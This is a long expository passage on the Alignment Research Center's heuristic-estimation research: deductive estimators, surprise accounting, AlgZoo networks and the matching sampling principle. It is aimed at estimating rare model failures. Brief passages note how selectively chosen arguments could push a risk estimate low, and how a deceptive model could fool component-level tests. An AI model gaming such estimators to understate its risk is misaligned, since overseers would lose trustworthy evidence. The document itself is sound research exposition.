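Deduction-projection estimators do something similar for networks with layers. They carry forward a simple model of the values at each layer, such as a normal distribution with given means and covariances. (A covariance measures how strongly two values rise and fall together.) The deduction step computes the distribution that the next layer would produce if its inputs followed this model exactly. The result is usually too complicated to keep, so the projection step replaces it with the closest model of the simple kind, typically the one with the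 same means and covariances. Mean propagation is a crude version that models the values as independent bits. Cumulant propagation is more refined and also tracks interactions among three or more values.

Each projection loses information. Suppose a standard normal input passes through a unit that replaces negative numbers with 0. The output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and the projection step replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. A second, identical unit would leave the true output unchanged, because that output is never negative, so the true mean would still be 0.40. But the fitted normal distribution includes negative numbers, which the second unit would set to 0, raising the estimate to 0.48.

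More serious errors occur when two layers share a computation that the model cannot represent. Suppose one layer passes on its input $x$ together with $h(x)$, a single bit that depends on $x$ in a thoroughly scrambled way. The next layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two bits match, which they always do. The simple model treats the first copy as a coin flip unrelated to $x$, so the estimator predicts a match half the time. Refining the means and covariances of either layer won't help. The estimator needs an argument showing that both layers compute the same function.

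### Properties of a good estimator, and where they conflict

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have:

- **Constants.** $\mathbb{G}(c \mid \Pi) = c$ for any constant $c$.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of a weighted sum, such as $2X + 3Y$, is the same weighted sum of the separate estimates.
- **Respect for proofs.** A proof that $Y \ge 0$ can serve as an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
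- **Irrelevant arguments** make no difference.
- **Repeating or reordering** the arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument relates $X$ to $Y$, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their separate estimates.

The properties about irrelevance and independence are informal, since nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities. The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

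An estimator can easily satisfy some of them at the expense of others. For example, an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far, respects proofs but isn't linear. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. The estimator then returns $1/2$ for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These estimates add up to 2, but the four products add up to 1 whatever $A$ and $B$ are.

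Cumulant propagation has the opposite trouble, and fails only at respecting proofs. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of $X$ with $Y$ is 0.9, and so is that of $Y$ with $Z$. If no argument mentions the covariance of $X$ with $Z$, the default is 0, and then

$$\mathbb{G}\big((X - 2Y + Z)^2\big) = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2.$$

A square cannot have a negative average. Raising the estimate to 0 would break linearity, because the terms would still add up to $-1.2$. It would also discard everything the estimator had computed. A better default for the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, the value we would expect if they were related only through $Y$. This gives a sensible estimate of $+0.42$. For pairs of variables, an algorithm can always find such defaults with moderate extra computation. When the missing information concerns interactions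 among many variables, the authors knew of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown.

### Errors an estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning. If you already expect to raise your estimate tomorrow, you should raise it today. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a property they call iterated estimation. For any set of arguments $\Pi$ and any subset $\Pi'$ of it,

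$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In the square root example, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5. The estimator's prediction of what it will return after the second proof should therefore also be 90.5, even though it will actually return 90.

A related property, error orthogonality, says that no other estimate the estimator could already make should help to predict the error. Take any $X$ and $Y$, and any subsets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ of $\Pi$. Write $e$ for the error that remains in the estimate of $Y$ after all the arguments in $\Pi$, and $g$ for the estimate of $X$ based on $\Pi_1$. Then

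$$\mathbb{G}(e \cdot g \mid \Pi_2) = 0.$$

If this were not zero, adding some multiple of the estimate of $X$ to the estimate of $Y$ would improve it. The condition that $\Pi_2$ lies inside $\Pi$ is necessary. For example, let $\Pi$ and $\Pi_1$ be empty, let $\Pi_2$ contain the proof that the first digit is 5, and let $X$ be that digit. For the better-informed outer estimate, the error is $90.5 - 90 = 0.5$ and the estimate of $X$ is 4.5, so their product is 2.25 rather than zero. This is not a flaw, since someone with more information can predict the errors of someone with less.

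Both properties are appealing but don't help much in finding an estimator. An algorithm might satisfy iterated estimation just by detecting when it has to estimate its own later output and returning its current estimate. The properties also place no direct constraint on simple inputs, because every equation they imply contains the code of $\mathbb{G}$ itself.

The paper therefore tries an objective version, which measures errors over a known distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of expressions. An estimator $f$ is "$X$-accurate" if

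$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0,$$

so that its errors are uncorrelated with the predictor $X$. For example, let $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent standard normal numbers, and let the estimator return $3c_2$. Its average error is zero, and its errors are uncorrelated with its own output. But it is not $c_1$-accurate, because anyone who sees $c_1$ can tell which way it is wrong.

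Christiano and colleagues tried to build accurate estimators for two hard problems, one of which was finding the average product of several correlated normal variables. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. They could efficiently compute approximately accurate estimates only under certain assumptions about the predictors.

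The other problem was estimating the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Linear regression on three predictors did produce an accurate estimator here, but it sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices whose entries are all positive. A more natural estimator avoided this mistake but was not accurate. The authors concluded that the objective approach is unlikely to succeed, and left open whether any formal version of the principle matches their intuitions.

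### Can selective arguments push an estimate anywhere?

For some quantities, a selective choice of correct arguments can mislead the estimator. Suppose $Y$ is the sum of 10,000 terms, each $+1$ or $-1$ with no visible pattern. The sum is probably within a few hundred of 0. But an advocate can raise the estimate to about 5,000 by proving the values of only the terms that equal $+1$, because the estimator counts all the remaining terms as 0.

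Adding an opponent doesn't solve the problem. A sum of 3,000 terms, of which 1,000 equal 2 and 2,000 equal $-1$, has a true value of 0. Suppose two debaters take turns revealing one term each, one choosing positive terms and the other negative. After 1,000 turns each, the first has added 2,000 and the second has subtracted only 1,000. The estimate is 1,000 too high because each positive term moves it twice as far as each negative term. Christiano and colleagues show that for some infinite sums, a debate like this sends the estimate to infinity even though the true value is finite. They also construct a quantity that provably lies between $-1$ and $1$, but whose estimate can swing between those two values forever as new arguments are added.

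They reply that an estimate can still be reasonable when nobody chose the arguments in order to mislead. Handling arguments that were chosen to mislead would require reasoning about who chose them and why, which this kind of estimator doesn't do. They also think the problem is confined to badly behaved quantities. For example, no selection of known facts about primes would shift the twin-prime estimate by much, and an argument that did would be a major discovery. But they have no definition of "badly behaved", and they concede that if subtler cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, the whole project would be in doubt.

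The concession matters for alignment because ARC wants computers to find the arguments. If developers rewarded a search for producing low estimates of a model's risk, it would favor arguments that lower the estimate over those that raise it. An estimator used this way would need some limit on which arguments the search may use, or a penalty for using them.

### The missing general estimator

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* left its main problem open, and the 2024 paper did not solve it. This objection is more serious than those about particular algorithms, because the six properties may be incompatible for any estimator that runs in a reasonable time.

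The main reason for optimism is how well informal heuristic arguments work. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously. Without a formal standard, it is hard to tell how often one could argue just as convincingly for something false.

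They propose a way to test candidate estimators. Researchers would collect informal arguments whose conclusions experts would be very surprised to see disproved, like the one about twin primes. A good estimator should accept a formal version of each argument, and adding misleading arguments should then not change its estimate much. They suggest keeping some examples secret, because a programmer could pass any published list by hard-coding the answers.

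ARC may not need a fully general estimator. ARC has since reported relatively general methods for problems that it can express as averages of random products, and something similarly specialised might be enough for neural networks. But with a specialised estimator, researchers would need some other reason to trust its estimates of rare failures. They can check an estimate of a network's average output by running the network on a few thousand inputs, but they can't do this for a failure that happens once in a trillion inputs.

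## Judging how good an explanation is

An estimator for neural networks needs a standard for comparing explanations. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) gives a working definition of an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss. In practice ARC usually estimates the model's accuracy, which is closely related to the loss and easier to discuss.

A mechanistic estimate, like the output of a deductive estimator, comes from the model's structure rather than from sample runs, but it can still be poor. For example, if a model has to choose one of ten positions, someone who has never looked at its weights might estimate its accuracy at 10%. This estimate is mechanistic, but it explains almost nothing. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

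### Squared error for a given amount of compute

The simpler test is to square the difference between the estimate and the true accuracy, and ask whether random sampling would have done better with the same compute. If the true accuracy is $p$, then running the model on $N$ random inputs gives an average squared error of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that, given suitable advice, some mechanistic method always does at least this well.

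One estimate can be close by luck, so the method has to match sampling on average over many models. Ideally, these models would be trained from different random seeds. A substitute that needs less compute is to make many variants of one trained model, each time adding enough random noise to its weights to change its accuracy noticeably.

### Surprise accounting

ARC's other test, surprise accounting, measures how improbable the model's behaviour still seems once the explanation is known, and adds the improbability of everything the explanation relies on. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The formula is

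$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The two terms are analogous to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound. Unlike length and looseness, they have the same unit, so it makes sense to add them.

ARC illustrates this with a Boolean circuit that has eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. NOT gates, which reverse a bit, are scattered among the connections. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 on all $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs.

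| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs being 1 is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Running the circuit on every input would not reduce this total, because each output of 1 would still add one bit.

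The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs 1 on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to $256 \log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 106 bits.

Each connection in the top half of the circuit has a counterpart in the bottom half, which gives 15 pairs. Where the inputs enter, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. Further in, either both have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 more bits, one for each pair. Corresponding signals therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of $-1$. If two corresponding gates are of different kinds, their outputs are still opposites, and if they are of the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. Without knowing the kinds, one should expect the correlation to halve at each of the three layers, which leaves $-0.125$ at the final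 gate. The chance that the circuit outputs 1 rises only to $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125$. Including the pattern adds 15 bits and saves about 15, so the total hardly changes.

It becomes worthwhile once someone notices that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. Describing this for the seven pairs takes 7 bits. It follows that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, because "not both" is the same as "not one or not the other". One of the two halves must output 1, so the final OR gate must too, and no surprise remains.

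To judge whether a better explanation could exist, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied it in reversed form to make the bottom half, and joined them with an OR gate. This involved 23 yes-or-no choices: 7 for the gates in the bottom half, 15 for its possible NOT gates, and 1 for the final gate. The explanation's total is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a shorter one. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised a list of facts, unless an account of how the network generalises has a lower total.

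### What the count leaves informal

ARC says a trained network is fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. This number can't be looked up directly. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit, but the true number is much lower if many nearby settings of the weights would work equally well.

The number of bits to count for the explanation itself is also partly a matter of judgement. Counting 1 bit for the final gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. ARC counts no bits for the circuit's overall layout, or for the idea of comparing the two halves connection by connection. Someone who tried a thousand ways of comparing them before finding one that worked should arguably add about 10 bits. Such choices hardly matter for the circuit, because 23 is so far below 107, but they could decide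 whether a complicated explanation of a real network is within its budget.

ARC has no strict definition of "mechanistic" either. In 2026 it offered prizes for new methods of estimating the outputs of random networks. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC awards the prizes at its discretion, and that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code written by language models.

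### An estimate for a maximum-finding transformer

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) applied heuristic reasoning to a transformer like those in the compact proofs study. His network takes ten different whole numbers from 1 to 64 instead of four, so it has about $5.5 \times 10^{17}$ possible inputs. He estimated its "soft accuracy", the average probability it assigns to the right answer.

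Wu's method takes each possible maximum in turn and follows the calculation from the weights to the output. It tracks each uncertain quantity by dividing its distribution into ten equally likely parts and storing the mean of each. With one part instead of ten, this would be mean propagation.

Wu computes the attention scores almost exactly from the weights. The share of attention that goes to the largest number depends on all ten scores, which he treats as independent. He does the same for the separate contributions to each output score. The whole estimate takes about three seconds on an ordinary computer.

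For the original network, the estimated accuracy was 0.99992 and the true accuracy was 0.99990. This was an easy test, since a guess of perfect accuracy would have been wrong by only 0.0001. Wu also ran a harder test on 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight. His estimates rose and fell with the true accuracy but were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Sampling would have a typical error no larger than this after 400 runs.

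Cherry-picking is unlikely, because Wu did not choose the method by looking at its results and it has few settings he could have adjusted to fit them. But he had not counted the method's total surprise, and he strongly suspected that it was over budget. So a reasonably accurate estimate can fall short of a full understanding.

### AlgZoo's three recurrent networks

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

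The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a list of internal values, called neurons, after each. If $h_t$ is the list after $t$ numbers and $x_t$ is the next number, then

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t),$$

where the $W$'s are tables of weights and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. After the last number, another table turns the neurons into one score per position, and the highest score is the network's answer. ARC measures accuracy on sequences of independent standard normal numbers.

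| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | almost exact, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | none that is adequate |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version of the 10-parameter network by hand. After the network reads the first number, $x_0$, one neuron holds $x_0$ if it is positive and the other holds its absolute value if it is negative, so the difference between the neurons is always $x_0$. After the network reads the second number, $x_1$, the difference is $x_1 - x_0$, and its sign shows which number is smaller.

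The trained network is a slightly inaccurate version of this. The difference between its two scores is $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, with positive coefficients that vary among six input regions. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the coefficients must be almost equal. They agree to about 1 part in $2^{11}$, which implies about one error in 13,000 inputs. The measured error rate is very close to this, and confirming it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

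The explanation uses about 40 bits. ARC checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights and made 4 comparisons between coefficients, counting 1 bit for each fact and comparison. It counted 11 bits for each of the two cases where coefficients had to be nearly equal. Training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, so ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation in training and is "relatively comfortable" claiming a full understanding.

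Checking regions one by one soon becomes impossible, because their number grows exponentially as the sequence gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure. It used the analysis to build by hand a version that is 99.99% accurate.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. If every number so far is negative, 0 takes the place of the maximum. At each step, neuron 2 adds the old values of both neurons, which gives the old maximum. Neuron 4 subtracts that maximum from the new number and replaces a negative result with 0. Three other neurons compare the latest number with the maximum of the whole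 sequence so far, or with the maximum after leaving out one particular earlier number. These maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand from this idea, and it is 99% accurate.

But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC has not matched to anything in its hand-built network. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors combine. So ARC understands part of the mechanism but has no adequate estimate of how often the network is right.

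ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on this network, and has published the problem as a challenge, although the target looks modest. At an accuracy of 95.3%, 1,000 random runs give a typical error of 0.7 percentage points and take just under 3 million multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Meeting the surprise-accounting standard would be harder still.

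### Readers' attempts to explain the largest one

Two readers took up the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One studied four neurons and found a simple formula that described their contributions well ($R^2 = 0.992$). The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern and called the account far from complete by ARC's standards, though someone replied that it was a good start.

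The other reader, Keane, looked at the whole network. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged its accuracy, so all of them seem to matter. Keane found that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Someone replied and asked Keane to turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, pointing out that this would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

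Keane then took the pattern of which neurons are at 0 at each step as known. Given this pattern, the rest of the calculation is ordinary multiplication by the weights, so the network's final state can be written down directly. This is much closer to what ARC wants, although Keane was unsure whether it met ARC's requirements. Nobody in the discussion accepted either account as a mechanistic estimate, and ARC's post still described the network as not understood in August 2026.

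Both readers learned about the network, but largely by running it. A formula with $R^2 = 0.992$ summarises the network's behaviour on the inputs the reader tried, and using it for other inputs assumes that the network behaves similarly on them. The formula also doesn't determine the network's accuracy, because the small part of the behaviour it misses might cause the network's errors on 4.7% of sequences.

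Keane's account has a related gap, because its formula for the final state includes only the two largest numbers. When Keane replaced all the other numbers with 0, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The network's errors therefore depend on the numbers the formula leaves out. Using the formula to estimate the accuracy would give about 100%, which is 4.7 points too high, and an estimate from only 100 random runs would usually be closer.

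### Explanations for people and explanations for algorithms

Most interpretability research aims for an account that a person can follow. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automatically converted small recurrent networks into Python programs and succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a recurrent network plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Some of the network's internal values represent planned moves in each direction, and particular groups of weights extend the plan until it reaches a target or an obstacle. In Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a public puzzle, entrants try to reverse-engineer the algorithm that each transformer has learned for finding the maximum of a list.

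ARC doesn't require explanations to be readable by people. Neyman and colleagues expect explanations to be written in a formal language, and think an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate.

A result can meet one standard and fail the other. In an earlier challenge, entrants had to recover the secret rule a transformer had learned. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2*, the organiser marked it as solved with an asterisk, because the winners had not found pseudocode for the network's version of the rule but had made a strong case that finding it was intractable. By ARC's standard, the missing pseudocode would not matter if someone could still deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, but a clear and correct description of a few neurons may earn almost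 no credit.

ARC's standard is useful because it shows what an explanation leaves out. A description of 5 neurons out of 16 can sound convincing, and how much is missing becomes clear only when someone tries to calculate an accuracy from it. Christiano makes the same point about a large model in *Returning to ARC*. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

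The disadvantage is that people can't easily check an explanation they can't read, so they have to trust the estimator. A partial explanation that people can read may also be useful long before anyone can calculate a loss from it, for instance if it reveals a mechanism that obviously shouldn't be there.

ARC's hand analysis of the small networks is fairly traditional interpretability, and ARC regards it mainly as a warm-up. Large language models easily perform the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to understand these small networks. Analyzing them neuron by neuron already fails at 432 parameters, so ARC is looking for an algorithm that produces the estimates.

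## The conjecture that analysis can match sampling

Running a network on random inputs gives an estimate of its average output, and more runs give a better estimate. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, with the same compute, an algorithm could estimate the average at least as well by analysing the network's weights, if it is also given a suitable short explanation of the network's structure. Neyman and colleagues set out several versions of the conjecture in 2025.

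### What the conjecture claims

An architecture $M$ is a network's layout without its weights. Adding weights $\theta$ gives a function $M_\theta$ that takes a string $x$ of random bits and returns a number. This setup can also cover structured inputs, because the first part of $M_\theta$ can be a program that turns the bits into, say, realistic pictures of animals.

In its simplest form, the conjecture is that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and every setting of the weights $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

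- the explanation is no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor: $|\pi| \le O(|\theta|)$
- the estimator runs in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$
- its error satisfies $\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$
- the estimator is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error match those of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, which is 10,000 runs for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, so the estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

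ARC limits the length of $\pi$ partly because it hopes to build the explanation while the network trains, which would be too slow if the explanation were much larger than the network. Neyman and colleagues also think it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain structure much larger than the object itself.

This version is flawed because the average is a single number, which $\pi$ could contain and $\mathbb{G}_M$ could print without analysing anything.

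To repair this, Neyman and colleagues give the architecture a second input, a context $c$. The explanation has to be ready before anyone draws $c$ at random, and the estimator then has to estimate the average over $x$ for that particular $c$. The condition on the error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

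For example, suppose $M_\theta$ plays out a chess game from position $c$, using $x$ for the players' random choices, and returns 1 if White wins. The estimator has to give White's chance of winning from a random position. An explanation could list the answers for some positions, but even a 100-bit context has about $10^{30}$ possible values, so no explanation of the permitted length could cover them all.

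$\pi$ can still contain the answer for architectures that ignore their context, but the conjecture also covers all architectures where the average depends on $c$.

The error only has to be small on average over contexts, because $c$ might be a program that $M_\theta$ runs on $x$. Since $\pi$ cannot depend on $c$, an estimator that was accurate for every $c$ would have to analyse arbitrary programs without help.

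### What "mechanistic" means

The conjecture would be trivial if it did not require the estimator to be mechanistic, because sampling already achieves the right running time and average error without using an explanation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Neyman and colleagues loosely describe a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the average from the structure of $M_\theta$, and say that their opinions about what qualifies are strong enough to guide research.

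Suppose $\pi$ contains only a simple heuristic argument that the average output of $M_\theta$ is 0. The estimator runs $M_\theta$ on 100 of its $2^n$ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, which is practically zero. It shouldn't generalise from these 100 outputs to the rest, just as a deductive estimator doesn't generalise from 1,000 terms of a sum to the others. If $M_\theta$ always returns 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists, but the estimator may not return 1 until it receives that explanation.

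The same rule that gives an answer that looks absurd here can work much better than sampling in other cases. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. For instance, $\lambda(12) = -1$, because $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ has three prime factors. The task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, which is about a billion.

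Sampling evaluates $\lambda$ at $m$ random numbers, adds up the results and divides by $m$. A mechanistic estimator can presume that $\lambda$ is $+1$ half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so it starts from an estimate of 0. It can then evaluate $\lambda$ at the same $m$ numbers, but it divides the sum by $2^{30}$ instead of $m$. Each $-1$ it finds lowers the estimate by $1/2^{30}$ and has no effect on its guesses about the remaining numbers. The rule allows the estimator to choose the $m$ numbers at random, but not to assume that the other numbers resemble them.

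With a million evaluations, sampling typically misses by about 0.001. If $\lambda$ behaves like a series of coin flips, the sum of all billion values has a magnitude of about 33,000, so the true average is about 0.00003 from zero and the mechanistic estimate is roughly thirty times more accurate than sampling. But nobody has proved that the values are unrelated, and if they were strongly related, the estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC claims that in that case some heuristic argument would show how they are related, and that adding it to the explanation would fix the estimate.

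The rule also applies to parts of a network. If two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. It also may not build a complicated object from the weights and then evaluate that object on 100 samples. ARC is this strict because tests of a deceptive model's components could be as misleading as tests of the whole model.

The lack of a definition makes the principle hard to refute. If an estimator does badly on some network, defenders of the principle can always reply that the explanation was incomplete. People can still test particular cases by proposing an algorithm and comparing its error with that of sampling.

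### Why analysis might keep up

Neyman and colleagues argue for the principle with a Boolean circuit that has 100 input bits. A naive argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples can detect the difference. They reason that some structure must explain it, because it is too large to be chance across $2^{100}$ inputs.

Several gates might reuse the same inputs. The explanation can then include this fact, and the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit. Or the output might depend only on the first 10 bits and be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, for no deeper reason. The explanation then only has to list the 10 bits, and the estimator can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations.

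If it has time to check only 512 of them, it can assume that half of the rest are ones. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling with 512 runs. This is why the principle is limited to matching sampling. When part of a network's behaviour is effectively random and there is too little compute to check all of it, knowing the structure helps only a little. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

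*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) discusses a broader conjecture from Neyman and colleagues that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure, including cleverer kinds of sampling. One argument for this treats the cleverer procedure as the architecture and its random choices as the input $x$. The principle, with $\varepsilon = 1$, then implies that a mechanistic estimator can match the procedure in about the same time. Wu and colleagues' intuition is that checking blindly should never beat choosing carefully what to check. They admit that the conjecture is bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

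### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so Neyman and colleagues have a "train and explain" version of the principle, which treats training as an algorithm $T$. From a random seed $s$, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, $T$ produces the weights $\theta = T(s)$. The conjecture is that every such $T$ has a matching algorithm $E$ that takes the same seed, produces the explanation $\pi = E(s)$, and runs in time $O(\text{Time}(T))$. Roughly, $E$ adds to the explanation as training adds structure to the weights. The error bound is the same as before, except that both sides are now averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

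If $E$ takes exactly as long as $T$, the alignment tax is 100%, which Neyman and colleagues consider small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. Because the guarantee averages over seeds, it covers a typical run of a given training algorithm but not every run. A seed that comes up once in a thousand runs could have a squared error hundreds of times larger than the limit without pushing the average above it.

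The estimator in this version doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. A training algorithm might try many random settings of the weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. $E$ can record this because it has access to the search, but it may have no short proof. Neyman and colleagues considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify. They would then allow the estimator $|\theta|$ times as long to run, which they don't expect to be feasible in practice.

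### Random weights and worst-case weights

The average-case version of the principle concerns random instances of an architecture. The context $c$ is the weights, or whatever else defines the instance, and $\theta$ is empty. The estimator needs no explanation, because random weights have no special structure to explain. In the worst-case version, the estimator has to work for every $\theta$, including weights that no training run would find, but it receives the most helpful explanation that exists.

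Nearly all of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results so far are average-case. They include the half-space and formula problems below, and Wu and colleagues' proof that analysis can match or beat sampling on sufficiently wide random networks with a fixed number of layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this proof to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and results for trained networks are still to come.

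The worst-case version has much less support. In 2025 Neyman and colleagues reported substantial but incomplete progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and the second can be anything. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, as of June 2026 ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure that someone points out. The author expects good toy examples to be very valuable and would see continued failure as a serious warning sign.

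An average-case claim can still be very demanding. Suppose the random instance is a computer program that stops within a million steps. Every program has some chance of being drawn, and the average error must shrink towards zero as $\varepsilon$ does. So the estimator must eventually get every program right, however elaborate the program's structure, without being given an explanation. Neyman and colleagues think such an estimator would probably have to do its own systematic search for structure.

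### Random half-spaces

The first problem ARC solved under the principle concerns $k$ random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ of length 1 in $n$ dimensions. Each vector $v_t$ defines a half-space, the set of all $x$ with $v_t \cdot x \ge 0$. (The dot product is positive when the two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart.) The task is to estimate the probability that a random $x$ lies in all $k$ half-spaces, which is also the probability that every output of a random one-layer ReLU network is active.

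Treating the half-spaces as independent gives a probability of $2^{-k}$. The true probability depends on the angles between the vectors, because vectors that point in similar directions have half-spaces that mostly overlap.

Let $h_t(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is in half-space $t$ and 0 otherwise. The product $h_1(x) \cdots h_k(x)$ is 1 exactly when $x$ is in all $k$ half-spaces, but it soon becomes too complicated to store. ARC's algorithm starts from the constant 1 and multiplies in one $h_t$ at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the polynomial of degree at most $d$ that has the smallest average squared difference from it. The estimate is the exact average of the last polynomial.

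With $d = 1$ the first steps are short enough to do by hand. Only the direction of $x$ matters, so we can let its coordinates be independent standard normal numbers. The closest linear function to $h_1$ is

$$\frac12 + \frac{v_1 \cdot x}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Multiplying this by $h_2$ and fitting a linear function again gives

$$\frac14 + \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{2\pi} + \frac{(v_1 + v_2)\cdot x}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

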